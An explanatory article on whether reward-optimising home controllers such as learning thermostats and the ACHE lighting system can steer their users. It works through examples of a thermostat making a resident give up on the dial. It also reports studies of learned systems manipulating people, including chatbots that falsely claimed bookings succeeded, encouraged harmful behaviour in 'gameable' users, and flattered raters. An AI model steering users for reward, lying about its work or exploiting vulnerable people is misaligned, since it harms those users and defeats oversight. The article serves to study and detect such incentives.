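# Can reward-optimising home controllers shift their users' behaviour, and how would this be detected?

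## What is a reward-optimising home controller, and what counts as shifting its user's behaviour?

A home controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat, that sets the heating, cooling, humidity or lighting of a home without needing an instruction each time. Most thermostats follow a timetable, and some revise it to suit the habits of the people in the house. A few, nearly all of them in research projects, learn by trial and error which settings score highest on a measure chosen by their designers. Engineers call the score a reward and the method reinforcement learning. People respond to the temperatures they get, so a controller that uses this method learns from people whose behaviour it also affects. The question is whether it could end up changing what they do, and whether that would raise its score.

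At seven on a January evening, a thermostat holds a living room at 19 °C. The resident either leaves the dial alone or turns it up to 21. Turning it up is an override, a manual correction of the controller's setting, and each override subtracts one point from the thermostat's reward. After enough cold evenings, the thermostat learns to warm the room before she reaches for the dial. Meanwhile, the resident learns too. She may have noticed that the room takes forty minutes to heat and started turning the dial up at 6:20, or she may keep a blanket on the sofa and no longer bother with the dial. In either case, the thermostat is now learning from someone who behaves differently from when it started. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation.

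Slow heating makes it harder to see how the user and the controller affect each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) ran a learned controller in an occupied house in Madrid and found that occupants may change the setting repeatedly when the floor does not warm at once. The researchers had explained the delay beforehand, but this had little effect.

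### How reinforcement learning works

The state is what the controller can observe at a given time, and an action is something it can do in response. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated a smart home whose state is the temperature, the humidity and the occupant's current activity. Its actions are to raise, hold or lower the temperature or the humidity. Its reward is −1 each time the occupant changes the temperature or the humidity. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

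The quantity to maximise is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the controller is short-sighted and only the next reward matters, while near 1 it is far-sighted. For a thermostat that makes one decision an hour, an override that comes a day later carries about 8 per cent of the weight it would otherwise have at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 79 per cent at $\gamma = 0.99$.

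Q-learning is one way to find a good policy. The controller keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the long-run reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the controller's earlier estimate.

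Suppose, with invented numbers for the January evening, that the estimate for "hold at 19 °C while the resident watches television" is −0.50, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The thermostat holds, the resident overrides it, and the reward is −1. The best action in the new, warmer state has an estimate of −0.20, so the step was worth −1 + 0.9 × (−0.20) = −1.18, which is 0.68 lower than the old estimate. The estimate moves down by a tenth of that gap, to −0.568. If the estimate for "raise to 20 °C" is −0.55, raising now has the higher estimate and the policy has changed. Had the resident left the dial alone, with the same −0.20 for the next state, the estimate for holding would have risen to −0.468 and the thermostat would have continued to hold.

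The controller improves its table of estimates only for the actions it tries. Suman and colleagues therefore use a standard compromise in which the controller mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. Random choices can make a real home uncomfortable in winter, so developers train the controller in a simulated building first, or have it imitate records of an existing thermostat. Many also replace the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states. This is called "deep" reinforcement learning.

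### Which controllers people can buy

With a fixed schedule, the device follows times and temperatures entered by the user or the manufacturer. An override today does not change tomorrow's settings. Such schedules are still central to the industry. For example, the Canadian thermostat maker ecobee's redesigned app, announced in *A Smarter, Simpler Way to Manage Comfort at Home* (2026), has a calendar in which users lay out their day in half-hour blocks marked Home, Away or Sleep.

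A preference predictor uses overrides as evidence of what the user likes and changes the schedule to match. According to Google's help page *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, earlier Nest learning thermostats do this with "weighted pattern-recognition". At first the thermostat adds every adjustment to the schedule, and later it adds only those that the user repeats on more than one day. The feature, Auto-Schedule, chooses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, so it does not try new temperatures to see what happens.

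A controller that learns by reward may well settle on the same temperatures as a predictor, but the two use different criteria. A predictor selects the setting the user would probably have chosen, while a reward learner selects the one with the highest total reward, including whatever follows from the user's reaction. Suppose a resident would choose 21 °C but would stop complaining about 19 °C after a fortnight. That eventual acceptance might lead a reward learner to favour 19 °C, but it would not give a predictor grounds to do so.

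Model predictive control, the usual choice in advanced building control, also optimises but falls outside this group. It uses a mathematical model of the building to plan the heating some hours ahead and minimise a cost function. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, call the boundary between model predictive control and some forms of reinforcement learning blurry, since both may use and update a model.

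The learning thermostats in shops look like preference predictors. Smart Schedule, a feature of Google's current model, learns from the user's adjustments, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. It can also change the timing of the sleeping temperature or add energy-saving periods when a phone's location or a motion sensor suggests the house is empty. The user can let it act alone, have it ask first, or switch it off. ecobee's Schedule Assistant proposes a new timetable for the user to accept or change. Google does not name Smart Schedule's learning method on that page, and ecobee names none for its assistant, so these descriptions are not enough to tell whether any part of either product learns by reward.

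Manjavacas and colleagues provide better evidence that reward learners are rare in homes. They call commercial controllers based on deep reinforcement learning "virtually non-existent" compared with conventional ones. Five of the seven authors work for the manufacturer Georg Fischer, and their paper presents a commercial controller of this kind, so they should know the market but also have some interest in describing it as empty.

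Research has been slow to move out of simulation. An earlier review by Wang and Hong, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), found that only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building of any kind. For homes, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published field tests of heating and cooling across four studies, with 30 of those days from a single study. They ran their own month-long test in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana in January and February 2025. The Madrid trial ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026. These tests total 86 days, although the list may have gaps and companies may run trials they do not publish.

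None of these trials tested a thermostat that loses a point per override, the obvious candidate for influencing its user. The Indiana controller kept learning after installation. Every midnight it revised its model of how the house gains and loses heat, along with the weights it gave to comfort and energy. Its reward counted energy cost, peak power and departures from a fixed timetable of the household's preferred temperatures (18 °C from midnight to six and 20 °C for the rest of the day), but not overrides. Overrides are also absent from the objectives that Mulayim and colleagues list for the four earlier studies, which were solar self-consumption, cost, energy, and a balance of comfort and energy. The Madrid controller did not learn in the house. Its developers trained it in a digital twin, a simulation of that particular building, and then froze the policy.

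### What counts as a behaviour shift

A behaviour shift is a difference between what a user does with the controller and what the same user would have done without it. Past behaviour is a poor guide to what the user would have done, because other circumstances change too. A household may override the controller less in April than in January only because the weather is milder. Behaviour can also shift when the user's heating settings stay the same. For example, a couple with a new baby might have turned the heating up this winter if they hadn't had the controller.

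Suman and colleagues formalise the same idea. They write $\pi_H$ for the policy that a simulated occupant learns in a home without the smart controller and $\pi_H'$ for the one it follows with the controller present, and they look for cases where $\pi_H' \neq \pi_H$. A simulation can compute both policies, but in a real home only one of them occurs. The criterion does not refer to the controller's reward, so unequal policies show that the occupant acts differently, but not why.

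"Without it" also needs defining. Compared with a manual dial, almost any automatic thermostat shifts behaviour, because people no longer get up to turn the heating on in the morning. A fixed schedule is a more useful comparison for a controller that learns by reward, because it also turns the heating on automatically, so any remaining difference in behaviour is due to the learning.

Overrides are ambiguous, and their absence is at least as ambiguous, so counting them is not enough to tell whether a controller has shifted its user's behaviour. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, concludes that the same override can mean discomfort, a mistaken prediction, a compromise between people who share a room, or an attempt to keep the bill down.

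Shifts also differ in how deep they go. The three depths below are working definitions.

- **A change while the controller runs.** The resident fetches a blanket at seven because the room is at 19 °C. Take the controller away and the blanket goes back in the cupboard.
- **A habit that outlasts the controller.** She moves to a flat with an ordinary dial and still reaches for the blanket at seven, without having thought about whether she would rather turn up the heat.
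- **A change in what the user prefers.** Offered any temperature at no cost or trouble, she now picks 19 °C, where she would once have picked 21.

In reinforcement learning terms, only a change of preference alters the user's own reward. With the blanket habit, the user likes the same warmth as before but gets it through a different routine. A new habit and a new preference can look identical from outside, so the test has to involve a free choice.

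Korus-Du and colleagues describe how households once relied on clothing, local sources of heat and shared warm rooms, and how central heating then helped to make steady, even warmth throughout the house seem normal. Central heating contributed to this change without optimising a reward. The change took much longer than any trial of a learning thermostat has lasted, and it also involved housing standards and social convention, so it is weak evidence of what one controller could do in one winter. But it does make it hard to treat a person's preferred temperature as fixed.

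### Incidental influence and steering

Incidental influence is a behaviour shift that the controller causes but is not rewarded for. Google's older thermostats are an example. Google suggests that owners who dislike a temperature chosen by Auto-Schedule change it at the same time each day for a few days, until the thermostat learns. Owners who follow this advice are adjusting the temperature partly to train the thermostat, which they would have no reason to do with a fixed schedule. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the thermostat is rewarded for this shift.

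Steering is a behaviour shift that the controller's policy causes because the shift raises the controller's reward. For example, the earlier thermostat, which loses a point per override, might sometimes undo the resident's corrections within ten minutes during training. At first she corrects it again, which loses it more points, but after a week she decides that the dial is useless and leaves it alone, so the thermostat stops losing points. If the training updates strengthen the habit of undoing corrections because weeks without overrides followed it, the thermostat is steering her. It doesn't need a plan or a model of the resident, since "because" in the definition refers to how training selected the action.

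A shift can also raise the reward by chance. Suppose the Madrid occupants had grown used to cooler rooms and lowered their comfort range. The controller would have used less energy and scored better. This would not count as steering, because the controller's policy was already frozen. The setpoints in the simulation also stayed constant, so during training it probably never encountered an occupant who changed them in response to its choices.

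None of these terms implies harm. The most common shift is probably that a user stops adjusting the dial because the room is already comfortable, which is what most people hope for when they buy a learning thermostat. If the reward penalises overrides, even this shift meets the definition of steering, because the policy makes overrides rarer as a result of the penalty. A user who gives up because the dial is useless also makes no overrides, so a reward that counts only overrides gives both outcomes the same score.

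## When would a controller earn more by changing its user?

A thermostat that loses a point each time the resident overrides it can lose fewer points by keeping the room closer to the temperature she likes, or by getting her to override it less often at the same temperature. An avoided override saves the same point either way, so which approach training favours depends on how many points the thermostat has to give up for each and how soon the overrides decrease.

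### The resident who gives up

In an invented example, a thermostat each day either serves the resident, by heating the room as she likes it, or ignores her, by leaving the room cold and undoing her corrections. While she still uses the dial, the thermostat loses 2 points on a day it serves her, 1 for energy and 1 for a single override, and 4 points on a day it ignores her, because she overrides it four times. Each ignored day also carries a 20 per cent chance that she stops using the dial for good, and after that the thermostat loses no points by ignoring her.

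Let $g$ be the discount factor for one day. Serving her for ever costs

$$C_{\text{serve}} = 2 + 2g + 2g^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-g}$$

Ignoring her costs 4 today. Tomorrow there is an 80 per cent chance that she is still correcting and the same cost starts again, so

$$C_{\text{ignore}} = 4 + 0.8\,g\,C_{\text{ignore}} = \frac{4}{1-0.8g}$$

The two costs are equal at $g = 5/6$, or about 0.83. Above that, ignoring her is cheaper.

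| Daily discount factor | Cost of serving | Cost of ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 0.83 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 19.2 |

Without discounting, ignoring her loses the controller 20 points in total, because she stops using the dial after an average of five ignored days. Serving her loses it 20 points every ten days for as long as she lives there. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the controller faces the same choice every morning that she still uses the dial.

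A daily factor of 0.83 corresponds to an hourly factor of about 0.992, which is quite far-sighted for a device that decides every hour. A thermostat with an hourly factor of 0.99 would still serve her. The threshold is higher for a more stubborn resident. If the chance of giving up is $p$ per ignored day, the daily threshold is $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.99 when $p = 0.01$.

Suppose the thermostat is also penalised for a cold room, losing 2 more points on every ignored day, including after she has given up. This raises the threshold from 0.83 to about 0.95, but it doesn't remove the advantage of making her give up. Once she has given up, the thermostat would start heating the room again, because serving her then loses it only 1 point a day, since she never touches the dial. A far-sighted thermostat therefore loses the fewest points by ignoring her until she gives up and serving her afterwards,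 which avoids the one override a day that she made even when served. The advantage disappears only if the thermostat loses at least as many points per day with a resident who has given up as with a served resident who still uses the dial.

These sums compare policies, but a learning controller still has to find the one that earns more reward. A resident gives up at most once, so a thermostat that learns in a single house gets very little experience of this. A developer can provide far more by training it over thousands of simulated winters, but only if the simulated residents can give up.

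### Incentives in general

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the broader phenomenon, in which an algorithm causes a change in its own inputs. Their main example is a recommender system whose designers measure how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. For the thermostat, the inputs are overrides. If they decline after the thermostat has spent a week undoing the user's corrections, the shift is auto-induced, whereas a decline due to a mild April is an ordinary shift.

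The term covers both incidental influence and steering, and it isn't a criticism. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash. Steering depends on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when a behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not. With a daily discount factor of 0, the controller's incentive to get a resident to give up is present but hidden, at least if the learning algorithm works as its designers expect.

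Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such openings before building anything. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate kinds of node stand for the agent's decision $D$, its utility $U$ (the reward) and everything else. An instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ exists if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows,

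$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(X_d) - U \,\big|\, o\,\big] \neq 0$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take under some decision $d$. $U$ is the total utility when everything follows the policy, and $U(X_d)$ is the total when only $X$ responds to $d$ instead. Suppose the thermostat heats the room properly for a week, but the resident's willingness to use the dial develops as if it had ignored her. She would override it less and the total reward would be higher, so the thermostat has an instrumental control incentive on her willingness.

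Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Choosing a whole policy at the outset counts as a single decision. There is no incentive to control a variable that the agent affects if no path leads from that variable to the utility, so the criterion closely matches the difference between steering and incidental influence.

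But as the paper acknowledges, the criterion shows where a controller might gain by changing its user, not how much it would gain. In the invented example, there is an instrumental control incentive at $g = 0.5$, although the controller clearly earns more there by serving the resident. Finding the path is therefore a reason to calculate whether changing the user would earn more.

The criterion also suggests a redesign. In *Agent Incentives*, the recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes, instead of for actual clicks, so it can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) draws the same contrast, with no control incentive on a variable that doesn't influence the reward. A thermostat could likewise lose points for the overrides that a model of the resident,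 fitted before installation, would predict at each temperature. It would then gain nothing by driving her to give up on overriding it. The drawback is that it would also gain nothing by adapting when she has a baby or comes to like a cooler bedroom, unless someone refits the model, and refitting it on data gathered after installation would bring the thermostat's influence back in.

### When preferences themselves can change

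Overrides are a crude measure of satisfaction, but even a perfect measure would not solve the problem, because a controller can also change what satisfies the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* as a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, has one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's action affects both the next state and the next $\theta$.

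Under their definition, a policy influences the person if it makes the likely course of $\theta$ different from its course under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition is broader than that of the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects.

In a toy example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Doing nothing is better over one step and ties over two. From three steps on, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step converts him. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of $\theta$, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile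 if the best long-run average reward after it exceeds the best without it. The same logic applies to the resident who gives up, although her case is worse in one respect, because she is still cold and has only stopped saying so, whereas Bob ends up satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might adopt. The objectives differ in which version of the person should judge the outcome.

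| Objective | Who judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Favours making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it allows almost any influence |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can hold people to old preferences, and can still change them |
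| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on $\theta$ allowed | Often leaves doing nothing, or close to it, as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Misses later harm, and makes the system less capable |
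| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may rate the result below inaction | May permit only inaction |

A system can have reason to change a person even when it optimises initial reward, which scores outcomes by that person's original preferences. This weakness is the least obvious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but the life of a poet makes him averse to being one. The assistant then has to keep him writing, because his original preferences still determine its reward.

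Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when every version of the person would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. It then excludes a policy if some version would rate another permitted policy higher and no version would rate that other policy lower. In the conspiracy example, only inaction qualifies.

These deliberately simple examples prove only that each objective can fail, and heating looks like an easier case than Bob's. If inaction means no heating in January, a resident would choose a steady 20 °C over an unheated house both while she likes 21 °C and after she has come to like 19 °C, so even ParetoUD would leave the controller many options. If inaction means a fixed schedule that already holds 21 °C, she would reject anything cooler while she still likes 21 °C. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and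 for a thermostat the result depends heavily on the definition.

### Do learning systems use such openings with people?

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) give the most direct evidence from real people. They first recorded volunteers doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, because training it on people directly would have taken too many trials. They tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online.

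In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial, and was itself rewarded whenever the person chose one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favour the target by giving it more. The researchers fitted the predictive network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. In simulations, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on trials where that square was unlikely to be chosen, so most of those rewards went unseen.

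In another task, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the participant. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it shows that a program can influence people without observing them.

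The last task most resembles a thermostat. A human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the adversary chose how much to return. In the other two tasks, the researchers had rewarded the adversary for the behaviour they wanted from people. Here they rewarded one version for its own earnings, so the investor's trust mattered only as a way to raise them. This version learned to repay generously in the early rounds and then cut its repayments sharply. In a test with 209 people, it earned significantly more than it would have by making random repayments. The researchers rewarded another version for equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap between the players in a test with 155 people, which suggests that the same method can serve people as well as exploit them.

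So a learned policy can steer real people, even when its reward doesn't include their behaviour. The conditions were much more favourable to steering than those in a home, though. The adversary controlled nearly everything relevant that happened to the volunteer in a short online task with small stakes, and it had trained on a model built from hundreds of people doing the same task. A thermostat controls only the heating, and a cold resident can fetch a blanket or replace the device. However, a thermostat can act over months, whereas the adversary had at most a few hundred trials.

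Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, study a reward much more like an override count. They trained large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings. Because no real users took part, the study can show what training does to a chatbot but not how people would react.

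Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a booking task, the chatbot's tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but discouraged users from travelling more often. This is close to the giving-up example, because a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to give a poor rating when the tool fails.

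In a therapy task, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from context and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it treated the others appropriately. A manufacturer that trained one policy on thousands of homes could miss a similar difference between households if it looked only at average results. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change in the chatbots. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

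A chatbot can influence its user more easily than a thermostat can, because it has already learned a great deal about people from text and can argue, flatter and lie, while a thermostat can only change the temperature. The researchers also chose settings where they expected problems, and they call the feedback in one of them unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead the people rating their answers.

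In April 2025 something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered and agreed with people excessively. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The episode involved real users but was not a designed experiment. The ratings changed the model, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the model changed its users' behaviour or earned better ratings by doing so.

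### The short-sighted controller

As far as the reward calculation goes, making the controller short-sighted removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward now but raises it later. With a discount factor of 0, the controller counts only the immediate penalty, which is 2 for serving the resident and 4 for ignoring her, so it serves her. The lighting controller in ACHE, a system that ran a real house by reinforcement learning, was short-sighted in this way.

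Influencing a user can also raise reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, a loss that a recommender takes into account only if it optimises over a longer horizon. The chatbots of Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two steps. The researchers saw no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps, which they attributed to unstable training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Similarly, after a resident corrects the temperature, a thermostat might overheat the room to prevent another correction that evening, leaving the bedroom stuffy.

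The training method can also lead a short-sighted controller to act for later reward. Krueger and colleagues showed this using learners with a discount factor of 0, which means they valued only immediate reward. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. In a small test game where giving up reward now brought a larger reward one step later, learners trained alone almost never made the sacrifice, but those in large populations often did. The selection step compares results that already include the benefits of earlier sacrifices, so it favours learners that happen to make them.

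They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and affected whether that type of user came back. Selecting among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. The simulation was built so that articles influence users, so the result concerns how much selection added to that influence. Regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the test game but did not work well for the recommender.

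A manufacturer could do the same thing without such an algorithm. Suppose it tries out two short-sighted thermostats, one that serves the invented resident and one that ignores her because of a programming error, and keeps whichever loses fewer points. The serving version wins a one-week trial. From the ninth day on, the ignoring version has the lower expected total loss, and after 30 days it has lost about 20 points and the serving version about 60. The length of the trial now plays the role of the discount factor. OpenAI also chooses between versions by comparing user ratings and usage in small trials before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company launched the GPT-4o update because of good results in such trials, although some testers had found it slightly off.

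Even without selection, a learner trained to value only immediate reward can learn to sacrifice it for later reward. Krueger and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on their test game five times with a discount factor of 0, and in three runs it kept making the sacrifice 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that seldom changes its action mostly meets situations that the same action has just produced, so it credits its current action with the benefits of its previous one.

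A thermostat that cannot observe whether the resident has given up can make a related mistake. Suppose it normally serves her but picks at random on one day in ten, so that it ignores her on one day in twenty. If she has a 20 per cent chance of giving up each time it ignores her, she will give up after about 100 days on average. Ignoring her then earns more reward than serving her even on a single day, so a thermostat with a discount factor of 0 will eventually learn to leave the room cold. By the definitions used here, this is incidental influence rather than steering, because random trials made her give up and the thermostat learned to exploit the change only afterwards.

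## What happened in a real house run by reinforcement learning?

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in a house near Boulder where a Q-learning program controlled the lights as part of a system called ACHE (Adaptive Control of Home Environments). Now and then the program made a room slightly dimmer than usual, and if Mozer didn't object often enough, it came to treat the dimmer light as the better setting. ACHE was penalised for every override, unlike the controllers in the Indiana and Madrid heating trials, whose rewards left overrides out. That makes it the closest real system to the thermostat that loses a point per correction.

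Mozer's *The Neural Network House* describes the building as a three-room schoolhouse from 1905. During a complete renovation in 1992, builders put in nearly five miles of cable to collect sensor data. ACHE could observe the light, temperature, sound and motion in each room, and whether the doors and windows were open. It could control 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the furnace, the water heater and two electric space heaters.

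### Putting a price on discomfort

ACHE had two objectives, to anticipate what the resident wanted and to save energy. Either would be easy alone, as Mozer points out, because a constant 70 °F (21 °C) would satisfy the resident and switching everything off would save the most energy. To pursue both at once, ACHE minimised an average cost:

$$J(t_0) = \lim_{\kappa \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+\kappa} \big(d(x_t) + e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

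Here $x_t$ is the state of the house at step $t$, $u_t$ is ACHE's decision, $d$ is the discomfort cost, $e$ is the energy cost, and $\kappa$ is the number of steps in the average. Since a cost is a negative reward, minimising $J$ is the same as maximising the average reward.

Mozer expressed both energy use and discomfort in money so that he could add them. Energy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. He measured discomfort by overrides, adding 1 cent to the lighting controller's total cost for each device the resident adjusted by hand. At these prices, one correction cost as much as running a 100-watt bank of lights at full brightness for 83 minutes.

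Mozer also describes two ways to set the system-wide exchange rate between discomfort and money. One estimates how much less work a resident does when ACHE does not meet their preferences. The other adjusts the rate over several months according to how much the household is willing to pay for gas and electricity. The second method would make the rate depend on the residents' own behaviour, so if a family economised through one expensive winter, ACHE could give less weight to its comfort afterwards.

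The lighting equipment was slow to respond, so a neural network tried to predict which part of the house someone would enter in the next two seconds, so that the lights could come on in time. This added two more small costs to ACHE's lighting controller, one when the network missed an entry and one when it lit an empty room. The slides *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, put this charge at a tenth of a cent, while Mozer's book chapter on the house puts it at one cent.

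### How the lighting controller learned

A lighting controller has to react within a fraction of a second, but learning from steps that short is hard because thousands of them may pass before the resident objects to a decision. Mozer and colleagues therefore divided time by events, such as someone entering a zone (usually a room) or a change in the daylight. ACHE made a decision at each event and treated everything up to the next event as a single step. If the resident reached for the switch during that step, ACHE attributed the penalty to the decision made at its start.

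The chapter gives a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0. With no weight on later costs, the Q-learning update becomes a running average:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow 0.7\,Q(x,u) + 0.3\,c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the step that has just ended, and $Q(x,u)$ is the estimated cost of lighting level $u$ in situation $x$. The controller chooses the level with the lowest estimate.

ACHE initially assumed that the resident had no preference about lighting. By Mozer's account, the light stayed off the first time he walked into a room, because darkness is cheapest. If he switched it on, ACHE learned that leaving it off would cost more than turning it on, and at his next visit it chose the lowest intensity. Each time he turned the light up, ACHE tried a brighter setting on the following visit. It took three or four visits to reach what Mozer calls "the lowest acceptable intensity". Because ACHE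 raised the brightness only after he asked for more, the level it settled on depended on when he stopped asking.

### Testing the resident

A controller that only responds to complaints never learns whether a dimmer light would have been acceptable. ACHE therefore occasionally "tested" the inhabitant, in Mozer's word. According to the chapter, it chose the next cheaper light level in 5 per cent of its decisions. If nobody complained, it lowered its estimate of that level's cost, and after enough tests without a complaint it rated the lower level as best.

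The published prices and learning rate are enough to calculate how many tests this takes. Suppose a 100-watt bank of lights is on for an hour at a time, and its power is proportional to its setting on a scale from 0 to 15. An hour at full brightness uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours and costs 0.72 cents. If the next cheaper level is 12, an hour at that level costs 0.576 cents, which saves 0.144 cents. Before the first test, the estimate for level 12 includes only its energy cost, because ACHE assumes the user has no preference.

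The resident complains at the first test, so the step costs 0.576 cents for energy plus 1 cent for the override. The new estimate is 0.7 × 0.576 + 0.3 × 1.576 = 0.876 cents, which makes level 12 look more expensive than full brightness. Each later test without a complaint brings the estimate back towards 0.576.

| Silent tests since the complaint | Estimated cost of level 12 (cents) | Cost of full brightness (cents) |
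|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.876 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.720 |

After three tests without a complaint, level 12 scores better than the current setting and replaces it. With one test in every 20 decisions, this takes about 60 decisions on average. The controller then tests the next level down. It never tests a brighter level, so the light gets brighter again only if the resident complains.

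One complaint is enough to reverse the change. It raises the estimate for level 12 from 0.679 to 0.948 cents, so full brightness becomes the usual setting again. It would then take another three silent tests to displace it. If he had complained at every test for a long time, the estimate would have approached 1.576 cents, and it would have taken six silent tests to bring it below 0.72 cents.

The time spent in the room also matters. If the lights are on for only ten minutes, dimming saves 0.024 cents, while a complaint still costs one cent. It then takes eight tests without a complaint, or about 160 decisions, to outweigh one complaint. On these figures, ACHE would dim a living room sooner than a hallway.

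Decisions can be roughly converted into days using the slides, which cover about three months of lighting data. The data contain some 8,000 events, all between seven in the evening and seven in the morning, or around 90 a night. If each event led to one decision, ACHE ran four or five tests a night across the house. If the events were spread evenly across the house's eight zones, 60 decisions in one zone would take most of a week, or longer if ACHE kept separate estimates for different conditions in the same room. The chapter's results cover 24 days. That is long enough for several rounds of dimming, but a slow change in what the resident tolerated would be hard to see.

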